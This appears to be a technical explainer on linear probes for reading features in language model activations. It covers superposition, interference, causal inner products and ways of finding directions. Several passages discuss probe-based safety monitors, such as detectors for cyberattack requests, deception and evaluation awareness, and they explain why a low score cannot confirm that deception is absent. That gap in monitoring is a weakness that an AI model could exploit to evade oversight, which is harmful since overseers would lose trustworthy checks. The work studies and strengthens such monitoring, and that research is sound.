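# Inner-product tests for features in language model activations

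## Activations, feature directions and the inner-product test

An inner-product test checks whether some property, called a feature, is present in the internal state of a language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and in the process turns every piece of the text into long lists of numbers. The test multiplies one of these lists, entry by entry, with a fixed list, called a direction, that stands for the feature ("this text is in French", "this answer is deceptive"). It then adds up the products and reports the feature as present if the total is high enough.

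The test comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, and is now used outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that informed the deployment of detectors in the company's Gemini models that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The inner-product test is the simplest of the detectors the paper compares, and most of the others build on it.

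### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, both parts add their output to the vector that was already there:

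vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + perceptron output

An activation, written h, is a model's vector for one token at one layer. In a large model, it has several thousand entries. Each layer adds to this vector, so the vector after layer 31 is the token's starting vector plus everything the first 31 layers have added at that position. A text of 1,000 tokens in a model of 80 layers yields 80,000 activations, so anyone who builds a test has to decide which ones to look at.

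Because of attention, an activation can carry much more than the identity of its token. The activation at the word "bank" can differ depending on whether the text is about money or rivers, and the activation at a final full stop can carry information about the whole text before it. The individual entries of the vector, however, seldom mean anything by themselves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment on word vectors. If all the vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, the model's outputs stay the same but the vectors' entries are completely different. No single entry is special in such a space, so researchers look for directions instead.

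### What an inner product computes

The inner product of two vectors w and h of the same length is the sum of the products of their entries:

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The inner product of w and h equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine similarity. Doubling the activation h doubles the inner product but doesn't change the cosine, so a large inner product can come from an activation that points along w or from one that is merely long.

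Researchers use both the inner product and the cosine. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of detecting and controlling concepts in language models, uses inner products with a w scaled to length one. This puts different directions on a common scale, but the length of h still affects the result. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares an inner-product test with a cosine version, which takes the activation's cosine with the average positive example and subtracts its cosine with the average negative example.

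Cosine similarity and the inner product with a fitted w also differ under a change of coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that one can transform a model's final vectors by any invertible matrix A, compensate in the vectors for the output words, and leave every predicted probability unchanged. Training therefore does not single out one set of angles as the true one, and they see no obvious reason why the ordinary cosine should track meaning. An inner product with a fitted w avoids this problem, because one can transform w by the inverse transpose of A and recover exactly the same scores. But if w is itself a difference between activations, it becomes Aw, and its scores change unless A only rotates or reflects the space. It is safest to think of w·h as a weighted sum, with the picture of arrows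 and angles as an aid.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Why should a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers reveal whether a text is in French? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis. In the informal statement of Park and colleagues, it is the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its space of activations. Elhage and colleagues write it as a sum:

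h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Each feature has its own representation vector a, and z is the feature's strength in the text. French being present means that the French vector is part of the sum.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that the inner-product test relies on. Linear representation is the claim that an activation h is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value z. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature also has a probe vector w whose inner product with h is close to z. The paper proves that accessibility is the more demanding of the two. The difference matters because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than the activation has dimensions.

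The idea predates today's language models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector closest to that of "Queen", as though gender were a fixed offset between word vectors. Such results depended on the choice of examples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

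Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer of an image-recognition network, without changing the network. They compared these "probes" to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured. Later layers receive no new information about the image, so the error falls because the network rearranges the information so that a linear classifier can use more of it.

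Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user choose the concept. To get a direction for "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They called this a concept activation vector and used it to measure, for instance, how much stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra. They warned that a randomly chosen set of pictures also yields a vector, which is a problem for every method in this family. To address it, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept only concepts that gave consistent results.

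Elhage and colleagues popularized the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025, but its meaning is still imprecise. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, is false. For example, researchers have found that some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that any counterexample is not one of those features. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that a claim about linear representation has no definite meaning unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

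The results of a linear probe can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello, then fitted linear probes to test whether its activations encoded the state of the board. Probes for "white stone or black stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes of the same model for "my stone or your stone" reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. From the first result alone, researchers would have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

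### The test, step by step

The procedure takes for granted that somebody has already found a probe vector w and a constant b, usually from labelled examples.

1. Choose a layer, and run the text through the model.
2. Choose the token positions: the last token, the model's answer, or the whole text.
3. At each chosen position compute the score, w·h + b.
4. Combine the scores into one number, for example by taking their mean or their maximum.
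5. Report the feature as present if that number exceeds the threshold.

Kramár and colleagues build their linear probe this way. They take activations from a middle layer of the model, average w·h over all the tokens of a request, and add b. They then apply a sigmoid function, which maps the result to between 0 and 1. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so it only changes the scale on which the threshold is set.

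To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose activations have three entries, the probe vector for French is w = (2, 1, −2), b = −1, and the threshold is 2.5. The text has three tokens.

| Token | Activation h | w·h | Score (w·h + b) | Cosine of h with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonjour | (4, 1, 2) | 5 | 4 | 0.36 |
| Anna | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| merci | (2, 2, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.44 |

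For "Bonjour" the inner product is 2×4 + 1×1 − 2×2 = 5, and the constant lowers the score to 4. The test detects French if it uses the maximum score over the three tokens, which is 4 and above the threshold, but not if it uses the mean, which is 2. The cosine ranks "merci" above "Bonjour", the reverse of the inner product, because the activation for "Bonjour" is longer.

The order of pooling and scoring also matters for the maximum, though not for the average. Averaging the three activations and then scoring the result gives 2, the same as averaging the three scores, because the score is linear apart from its constant. Taking the largest value of each entry across the tokens gives (4, 2, 2), which scores 5, and no token in the text has that score. Wu and colleagues take the maximum of the scores, whereas *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* pools the activations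 first, so "max" refers to two different tests. Scoring token by token also lets one colour the text by score and see where a high reading came from, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

No way of combining token scores is best for every feature. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of detecting whether a conversation could lead to significant harm, as when a user asks for medical advice. They used the 31st of 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, choosing the layer by testing alternatives on their training data. The mean and two kinds of weighted average did best, and the last token alone did consistently badly. They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its words. The maximum came close to the averages only on a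 set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have determined the stakes. The maximum works better than the mean for a feature confined to one passage, since a single malicious sentence in a long document barely changes the mean.

Whether the test works can depend on the layer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on directions meant to distinguish prompts that look like evaluations of the model from prompts that look like ordinary use. The directions, applied at the last token, worked best in the middle to late layers of five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they separated the two kinds of prompt only in the first few layers and performed close to chance in the rest.

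Despite the choices it requires, the procedure is attractive because it takes little compute. The model already computes its activations when it answers, so the test adds only one multiplication and one addition per entry. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that this takes about a million times less compute than having a second language model read the conversation.

### Confirming presence and confirming absence

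People use the test to confirm either that a desired feature is present or that an unwanted one is absent. For example, a developer might want to know that a medical assistant represents a conversation as urgent, or that an answer is not deceptive. A monitor like the one for Gemini relies on the second use, since every request that scores below the threshold goes through as though it were harmless.

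The test has to be more reliable to establish that a feature is absent than that it is present, although the arithmetic is the same. An investigator can check a report of presence by reading the flagged text, looking at the tokens that scored highest, or trying a second method on the same case, and has a fair chance of finding out if the report was wrong. A low score gives the investigator nothing to follow up. It may mean that the feature is absent, or that it was present at another layer or token, or in a form that this w does not pick up. Barez and colleagues make the last point about refusal, where a model declines a request. Researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing, but this does not show that refusal takes no other form inside the model.

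The evidence is also lopsided, because ordinary text usually supplies millions of examples without the feature, while examples with it may be scarce. For something like deliberate deception by a model, they may be artificial. Yet a claim that the feature is absent depends on how the test behaves on examples that have it, including kinds nobody has thought to collect.

Claims of absence tend to be broad. "This model does not deceive" is a claim about every answer the model gives, whereas "this answer is deceptive" is about only one. Elhage and colleagues thought that identifying and listing every feature in the model was a promising way to gain confidence in the broad claim, because one could then check that none of the features involved deception. A test with a single direction covers far less than such a list would.

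### The premises of the argument

Both uses rest on the same argument, which has four premises.

1. **The feature has a direction.** In this model, at this layer, there is a probe vector whose inner product with the activation rises and falls with the feature.
2. **The direction found is the right one.** The probe vector in use follows this feature, and not some other property that happened to accompany it in the examples.
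3. **The threshold separates presence from absence.** Cases with the feature score above it, and cases without the feature do not.
4. **All this still holds where the test is used.** The first three premises remain true for new kinds of input, later in a conversation, and in whatever version of the model is then running.

If all four premises are true, we can conclude that the feature is present when the score is above the threshold and absent otherwise. These conclusions depend on different halves of the third premise. Confirming presence requires that no case without the feature scores above the threshold, while confirming absence requires that every case with the feature does.

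## What an inner product measures when features share the same space

The argument's first premise was that some probe vector gives a score that rises and falls with the feature. Superposition makes this hard to guarantee because the features' directions have to overlap, so a score meant for one feature also changes with others.

### Signal and interference

Suppose that linear representation holds, with strengths z and representation vectors a:

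h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The inner product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate inner products. For wᵢ, the probe vector of feature i, this gives

wᵢ·h = zᵢ(wᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(wᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over every feature j other than i. The term in front is the signal and the sum is the interference. Another feature interferes in proportion to its own strength and to wᵢ·aⱼ, the overlap of its representation vector with the probe vector. A positive overlap raises the score and a negative one lowers it. A feature that is absent has z = 0 and adds nothing, however large its overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, add one more term for whatever part of the activation the features do not account for. I will be convenient to call that part noise.

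A two-dimensional example can show the effect of interference. Feature 1 is "in French", feature 2 is "about France" and feature 3 is "computer code". Their invented representation vectors are a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a₃ = (−0.6, 0.8), all of length one. The threshold is 0.5, and every feature has strength 1 when present.

| Features present | Activation h | Score with w = (1, 0) | Score with w = (1, −0.75) |
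|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 1.6) | 1 | −0.2 |

The obvious probe vector for French is its own representation vector, (1, 0). A test with this probe wrongly flags an English text about France, which scores 0.6, and misses a French comment in a computer program, which scores 0.4. When all three features are present, the two errors cancel and the score is exactly right.

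The probe vector (1, −0.75) removes the first error. It is perpendicular to a₂, so feature 2 no longer affects the score, and it still gives feature 1 a score of 1. But its length is 1.25, so random noise in the activation moves the score 1.25 times as much as before. In general, cancelling one overlapping feature in this way multiplies the noise by 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two representation vectors. This factor is 1.25 when cos θ is 0.6, about 3.2 when it is 0.95 and about 7 when it is 0.99. The new probe vector also doubles the interference from feature 3, from −0.6 to −1.2.

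No probe vector (p, q), with any threshold, detects feature 1 correctly in every combination. It would have to score features 1 and 3 together higher than feature 2 alone. Those scores are 0.4p + 0.8q and 0.6p + 0.8q, so p would have to be negative. But p is also the score of feature 1 alone, which has to be higher than 0, the score of an input with none of the features. The eight possible combinations still give eight different activations, so someone with a list of them could look up which features were present.

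### Linear representation without linear accessibility

In the example, French is linearly represented but not linearly accessible, because no inner product recovers it. Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions a model needs to avoid this. They assume m features, at most k of which are active on any one input, and require every score to be within a fixed error ε of the feature's true strength for every combination of k features.

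About k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features and read each one with an inner product when k are active at once, and the paper proves that at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of features a model can store this way therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions required grows much faster with k than with m, and roughly quadruples when k doubles.

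With nonlinear methods, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover the features. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a signal from few measurements. One such method considers all the combinations of features that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest total strength. It requires a list of every representation vector in advance, and nobody has that list for a real language model.

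To prove that k² log m dimensions suffice, we can choose the representation vectors at random and use each as its own probe vector. With that many dimensions, it is very likely that no two of them overlap by more than ε/k. At most k features are active, so the interference adds up to less than ε.

The lower bound is harder to prove. The proof starts with a table of all the overlaps wᵢ·aⱼ, with m rows and m columns. If the test works, the diagonal entries are close to 1 and the others are small, so the table resembles an identity matrix. But the vectors have only d entries each, so the table has rank at most d, and by a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix this close to the identity must have a high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must therefore contain a pair with an overlap above ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies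 that some probe vector overlaps this much with at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift its score in the same direction, so an input on which exactly k such features are active makes the score wrong by more than ε.

Real tests usually need only a yes or no, not an estimate of a feature's strength. Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds in this case, where features are simply present or absent and the linear test has a constant and a threshold.

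A threshold helps for some arrangements of features. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension, with representation vectors 1 and −1, so the activation is z₁ − z₂. The best linear estimate of either feature explains only half of its variance, however rarely the two occur together. But a threshold of 0.5 detects feature 1 correctly except when both features are present. The activation is then 0, the same as when both are absent, so no method could distinguish the two cases.

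### The worst case and the typical input

A guarantee for every combination of features has to cover combinations that may never occur in text. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead for a guarantee that holds with high probability for a typical input. If the representation vectors are random, each serves as its own probe vector and there is no noise, it is enough that

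d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ) / ε²

Here δ is the allowed probability that any of the m scores is wrong by more than ε. The requirement now grows with k instead of k².

Suppose 1,000,000 features have random directions of length one in 4,096 dimensions. Two of these directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with either sign. By a bound that Shi and colleagues review, no arrangement of this many unit-length directions can have a much smaller root-mean-square overlap. If 20 features are active, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, and the interference is typically about √20 × 0.016, or 0.07. But if the 20 active features are the ones that overlap most with a given probe vector, the interference is about 1.35, which is more than the signal of a feature at full strength. With k active features in d dimensions, interference grows with √k in the typical case and with k in the worst case,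 while overlaps shrink only with √d. Keeping the interference small therefore takes a number of dimensions proportional to k in the typical case and to k² in the worst case.

With k = 20, m = 1,000,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Vompa's formula gives about 3,060 dimensions. With the same settings, the random construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 103,000. A large model's activations, with several thousand dimensions, could meet the first requirement but not the second. An inner-product test could then work on almost all inputs and still fail on some particular combination of features.

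An error of ε = 0.5 is the largest at which a threshold of 0.5 still separates features of strength 1 from absent ones. A feature present at strength 0.6 could score as little as 0.1, so weak features need either more dimensions or a lower threshold. The formula covers all million features at once, whereas the same inequality applied to a single probe vector gives only about 850 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real model, and this is the largest uncertainty in the estimate. If 200 are active instead of 20, the requirement rises from 3,060 dimensions to about 30,600.

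Many language models scale each activation to a fixed length before a layer processes it. Vompa points out that this shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. The test's threshold, however, stays the same. Twenty nearly perpendicular features of strength 1 add up to a vector of length about 4.5, and 80 of them add up to one of about 8.9. If the test uses rescaled activations, a feature's score therefore falls by half when the number of active features rises from 20 to 80.

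Vompa checked the theory on simulated data, with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions and 40,000 trials for each setting. A refined estimate based on the normal distribution came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. The simulations drew feature directions at random, as the theory assumes. The theory also assumes that feature strengths are independent of feature directions. Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

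### Features that occur together

Training does not place features at random. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of about 1.6 million blocks of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress each record into a few hundred dimensions and reconstruct it. Each word was a feature, so they knew every feature and its direction.

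The network gave words that occur together overlapping directions, which made the interference useful. "December" raised the score of "Christmas", which often does appear in texts that mention December. "Beatles" was too rare to get a direction nearly to itself. The network could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only word present, but did much better in real passages, where the names of the band members contributed to its score. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction.

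Prieto and colleagues explain why training favours this arrangement. Language models, like their network, are usually trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Keeping every feature separate requires weights whose total squared size grows with the number of features, whereas if correlated features share directions, the total grows only with the number of dimensions. In their experiments, words clustered by meaning when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them.

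This breaks the assumption behind Vompa's guarantee. If the active features tend to be the ones that overlap, their contributions no longer cancel like random numbers. This may do no harm on familiar text, where the interference points towards the right answer, but it causes problems when features appear in unusual combinations. A passage about December with no mention of Christmas gets a raised score for Christmas. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", where the expected support from December is missing. Prieto and colleagues also note in a footnote that when the correlations in new data differ from those in training, the interference no longer lines up with the signal.

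Rare features are also harder to read with an inner product. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear method could explain at least half of the variance for only the 522 most frequent words. Reaching that threshold for another 4,073 words required a nonlinear step. Their network is much simpler than a language model, but many of the features people want to monitor are rare too.

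There is some evidence that overlap also causes errors in language models. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, measured the angles between the activations for separate concepts and used them to predict where a model would fail to combine the concepts. On two-step reasoning questions and factual questions asked in different languages, smaller angles went with more wrong answers. They first had to subtract the average activation of each type of prompt, because differences between prompt types otherwise dominated the angles. The result is a correlation, and it concerns the model's own answers rather than a probe's scores. It is consistent with the two-dimensional example, in which features at a small angle can be separated, but separating them magnifies noise.

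Overlap can help in one study and hurt in another, plausibly because Prieto and colleagues measured reconstruction on the kind of text the network was trained on, while Lu and colleagues looked for combinations that models handle poorly.

### Reading a feature and writing it

The interference formula contains the overlap between one feature's probe vector and another's representation vector. The overlap between two representation vectors does not appear in it. Garg and colleagues use this to build a striking case. Start with perpendicular vectors of length one: c₁, c₂ and so on for the features, plus two extra vectors, p and q. Then set

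aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and wᵢ = cᵢ + 3q

Each probe vector has an inner product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with every other feature's, so the test measures every feature perfectly. But the cosine between a feature's probe vector and its representation vector is only 0.1, while the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of 0.9. The same construction works for far more features than dimensions if the starting vectors are nearly perpendicular.

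The cosine between two vectors can therefore be misleading whether it is low or high. If two methods find nearly perpendicular vectors for the same feature, both may be right, since one may have found the vector used to read the feature and the other the vector the model adds to represent it. If two features have very similar representation vectors, an inner product may still distinguish them.

The probe vectors in this construction have length √10, so they again magnify noise, here about 3.2 times as much as a vector of length one would. Garg and colleagues also prove that the strange geometry disappears when all probe and representation vectors have a length close to one and the errors are small. Each feature's two vectors must then nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

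Park and colleagues found a way to convert one kind of vector into the other, at least at the end of the model. A language model computes the inner product of its final activation with an output vector for each word in its vocabulary, and a higher result makes that word more probable as the next word. The difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" is therefore a probe vector whose inner product with the activation gives the log odds of "queen" over "king". One can find the matching representation vector by comparing the activations for "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England". Adding this vector to an activation makes the model more likely to output the female word.

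Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. Gender and language are separable because each combination of the two has its own word ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be changed into both. Park and colleagues prove that the representation vector of one concept is perpendicular to the probe vector of every concept causally separable from it, which is the condition for zero interference.

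The causal inner product is a different way of multiplying two vectors, uᵀMv instead of u·v, with the matrix M chosen so that the probe vectors of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Multiplying a probe vector by this same M turns it into the representation vector, up to scale. For features 1 and 2 of the earlier example, the probe vectors that avoid interference are w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25), and the matrix is

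M = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. The ordinary inner product of w₁ and w₂ is about −0.94, but w₁ᵀMw₂ is 0. Multiplying by M gives Mw₁ = (1, 0) and Mw₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are a₁ and a₂. Researchers had used "linear representation" for the shared difference between word pairs, for a vector that reads a concept and for a vector that changes it. The causal inner product shows how to get from any of these to the others.

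The choice of inner product therefore matters for a test. Anyone who uses a representation vector directly as a probe vector assumes that M is the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that separable features are perpendicular in the ordinary sense. In the example, that assumption produced the false alarm for an English text about France. Multiplying a₁ by the inverse of M gives the probe vector (1, −0.75), which avoids the false alarm.

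To estimate M, Park and colleagues take the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated in a randomly chosen word. The assumption does not determine a unique M, and they chose the simplest version without claiming a principle for it. They tested the method on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and the exceptions were mostly pairs of related concepts, such as different verb forms. A direction calculated from French and Spanish word pairs separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not. One concept, the relation between a thing and its parts, showed no common direction.

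The causal inner product has two limits when used for inner-product tests. Park and colleagues studied only the final activations, where the output vectors define what reading means, while most tests use middle layers. Also, no inner product can make more vectors exactly perpendicular than there are dimensions, so no matrix M can make features 1, 2 and 3 all perpendicular to each other in two dimensions. The causal inner product can correct for a skewed coordinate system, but it cannot remove the interference that comes from superposition.

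### Features that are not single directions

So far each feature has had one representation vector and a strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one vector. They call a feature irreducible if it cannot be split into either two statistically independent parts or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, would count as two separate features if they were independent. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months in the same way.

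A circle takes two directions, u and v. If Monday is at angle 0, each following day is a seventh of a turn further on, and day number t adds

cos(2πt/7)·u + sin(2πt/7)·v

to the activation. A single inner product reads the circle from one side. If the probe vector points at Monday, then Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. A threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday, but with a margin of only about 0.2 on either side, so moderate interference is enough to confuse it with Tuesday. For the months, neighbours score 0.87, and the margin shrinks to less than 0.07 at the best threshold.

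One threshold can also pick out a run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend. It cannot pick out only Monday and Thursday, because a straight line cuts a circle into two unbroken arcs. Identifying the day takes two inner products, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Within the plane of the circle, no inner product is high for all seven days, since their scores add up to zero. Engels and colleagues found a further direction that reflects how strongly the feature is active, so the shape resembles a cone. A probe vector along the cone's axis could in principle detect that some day is present without showing which.

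Some models use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted two inner products to the cosine and sine of the day, moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a feature can be readable in a model that does not use it successfully for the task.

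A circle in a plot of activations can consist of several separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. In the network of Prieto and colleagues, the months were twelve separate features, and several could be present in the same passage. They formed a circle because neighbouring months occur together more often. The researchers contrast this with features that encode a value, using another network that they trained to judge the relative positions of American cities. It stored each city's coordinates along two directions, although no pair of cities appeared more than once in the data. For separate months, the inner product should indicate whether each month is present, and two high scores can both be right. For a value such as a position on a map, a single inner product gives one coordinate.

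*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) extends the idea to curves and surfaces. Suppose the activation contains a point on a curve, φ(t), where t is a song's release year. The inner product w·φ(t) is then a function of the year, and the shape of the curve determines which functions are possible. If the curve were a straight line with evenly spaced years, every score would rise or fall steadily with t. A threshold on the score could select songs released after 1980, but not songs from the 1980s alone. If the curve bends through more dimensions, some probe vectors give a score that peaks in a particular decade.

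Modell's method searches for the functions of a concept that inner products can predict best. It was applied to the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books, and to the locations of about 17,400 places in the United States, using activations from Llama 2-7b. The model roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of the states. Adding the curve's point for a chosen year to the model's activations shifted the release years it gave towards that year, most strongly in the first half of the layers.

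At layer 16, the inner products for the decades explained only 34% to 44% of the variance of their target functions on new examples. The method also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, which is doubtful for dates because songs from the same decade tend to share styles and artists. An inner product therefore gives some information about a song's decade, but with considerable error on any single title.

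## How a feature direction is found

An inner-product test needs a probe vector, and researchers have several ways of getting one. Most start from activations on texts that have the feature (the positives) and texts that lack it (the negatives). Others start from unlabelled activations or from the model's output vocabulary. Some methods estimate the representation vector a, and others estimate the best probe vector w. As the previous section showed, these two vectors can be far apart.

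### Difference-in-means

The simplest construction averages the activations in each set and subtracts:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation of the positives and μ₀ that of the negatives. The method needs labels but no fitting procedure.

If linear representation holds, each activation is a sum of representation vectors, and so is each average. For feature i this gives

μ₁ − μ₀ = Δzᵢaᵢ + Σ Δzⱼaⱼ

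where Δz is a feature's average strength in the positives minus its average strength in the negatives, and the sum runs over all the other features. If every other feature is equally strong on average in both sets, the sum vanishes and the result is aᵢ, up to scale. Difference-in-means therefore estimates the vector that writes the feature, and the test then uses it for reading. In the earlier French example, this was the probe vector (1, 0), which gave an English text about France a score of 0.6.

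The method assumes that the feature shifts the average activation. Shi and colleagues point out that differences between averages can miss a property that changes only the shape of the distribution. For example, a feature that pushes half of the activations one way and half the opposite way by the same amount would contribute nothing to μ₁ − μ₀.

### Correcting for correlated noise

Activations vary a great deal among texts with the same label. If the noise in one entry tends to accompany noise in another, a probe vector can use the second entry to cancel part of the noise in the first. The covariance-corrected direction does this:

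w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of entries varies together around the average of its own set. Ronald Fisher introduced this method, called linear discriminant analysis, in 1936. It gives the largest possible separation, where separation is the distance between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a set.

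Suppose that activations have two entries, the mean difference is (1, 0), each entry has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. Difference-in-means uses only the first entry and gets a separation of 1. The second entry has the same average in both sets, so it is useless alone, but it rises and falls with the noise in the first. With

Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

the corrected direction is (5.26, −4.74), which is proportional to (1, −0.9). The average scores along (1, −0.9) still differ by 1, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.81 − 2×0.9×0.9 = 0.19. The standard deviation is then 0.44 and the separation about 2.3.

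If the correlation disappears in the texts where the test is later used, the subtraction adds the second entry's noise without cancelling any. The variance becomes 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and the separation becomes 0.74, worse than plain difference-in-means. The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a random case with the feature scores above a random case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The figures are for normally distributed noise.

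| Correlation where the test is used | Separation with (1, 0) | AUROC | Separation with (1, −0.9) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| −0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The corrected direction works better than the plain difference as long as the correlation stays above 0.45. Using it assumes that the noise will keep roughly the pattern it had in the training data. Researchers looking for a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models limited this risk by applying the correction only when they tested on statements of the same kind as the training set. They used the plain difference everywhere else.

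The correction also takes more data. An activation in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 entries, so Σ contains about 2.7 million distinct numbers. Σ has no inverse if there are fewer examples than entries. The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ. A larger multiple brings the result closer to plain difference-in-means.

### Logistic regression

A linear probe usually comes from logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability,

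p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and chooses w and b to minimise the average of −log p over the positives and −log(1 − p) over the negatives. With unlimited data, and normal noise that has the same covariance in both sets, this leads to the covariance-corrected direction. Logistic regression therefore makes the same bet on the noise without ever computing Σ.

Training sets often have fewer examples than an activation has entries, in which case many different vectors separate the labels perfectly. If training runs long enough, logistic regression moves towards the vector with the widest gap between the nearest positive and negative examples, so a few borderline examples determine the direction. Most practitioners add a penalty on the length of w, which reduces this dependence. In the LLaMA-2 experiments, logistic regression and difference-in-means generalized about equally well to new kinds of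 statement in the larger models.

### Principal components of paired differences

Another family of methods takes differences between pairs of activations and asks along which direction they vary most. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, called linear artificial tomography (LAT), the researcher pairs up activations at random and scales each difference to length one:

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

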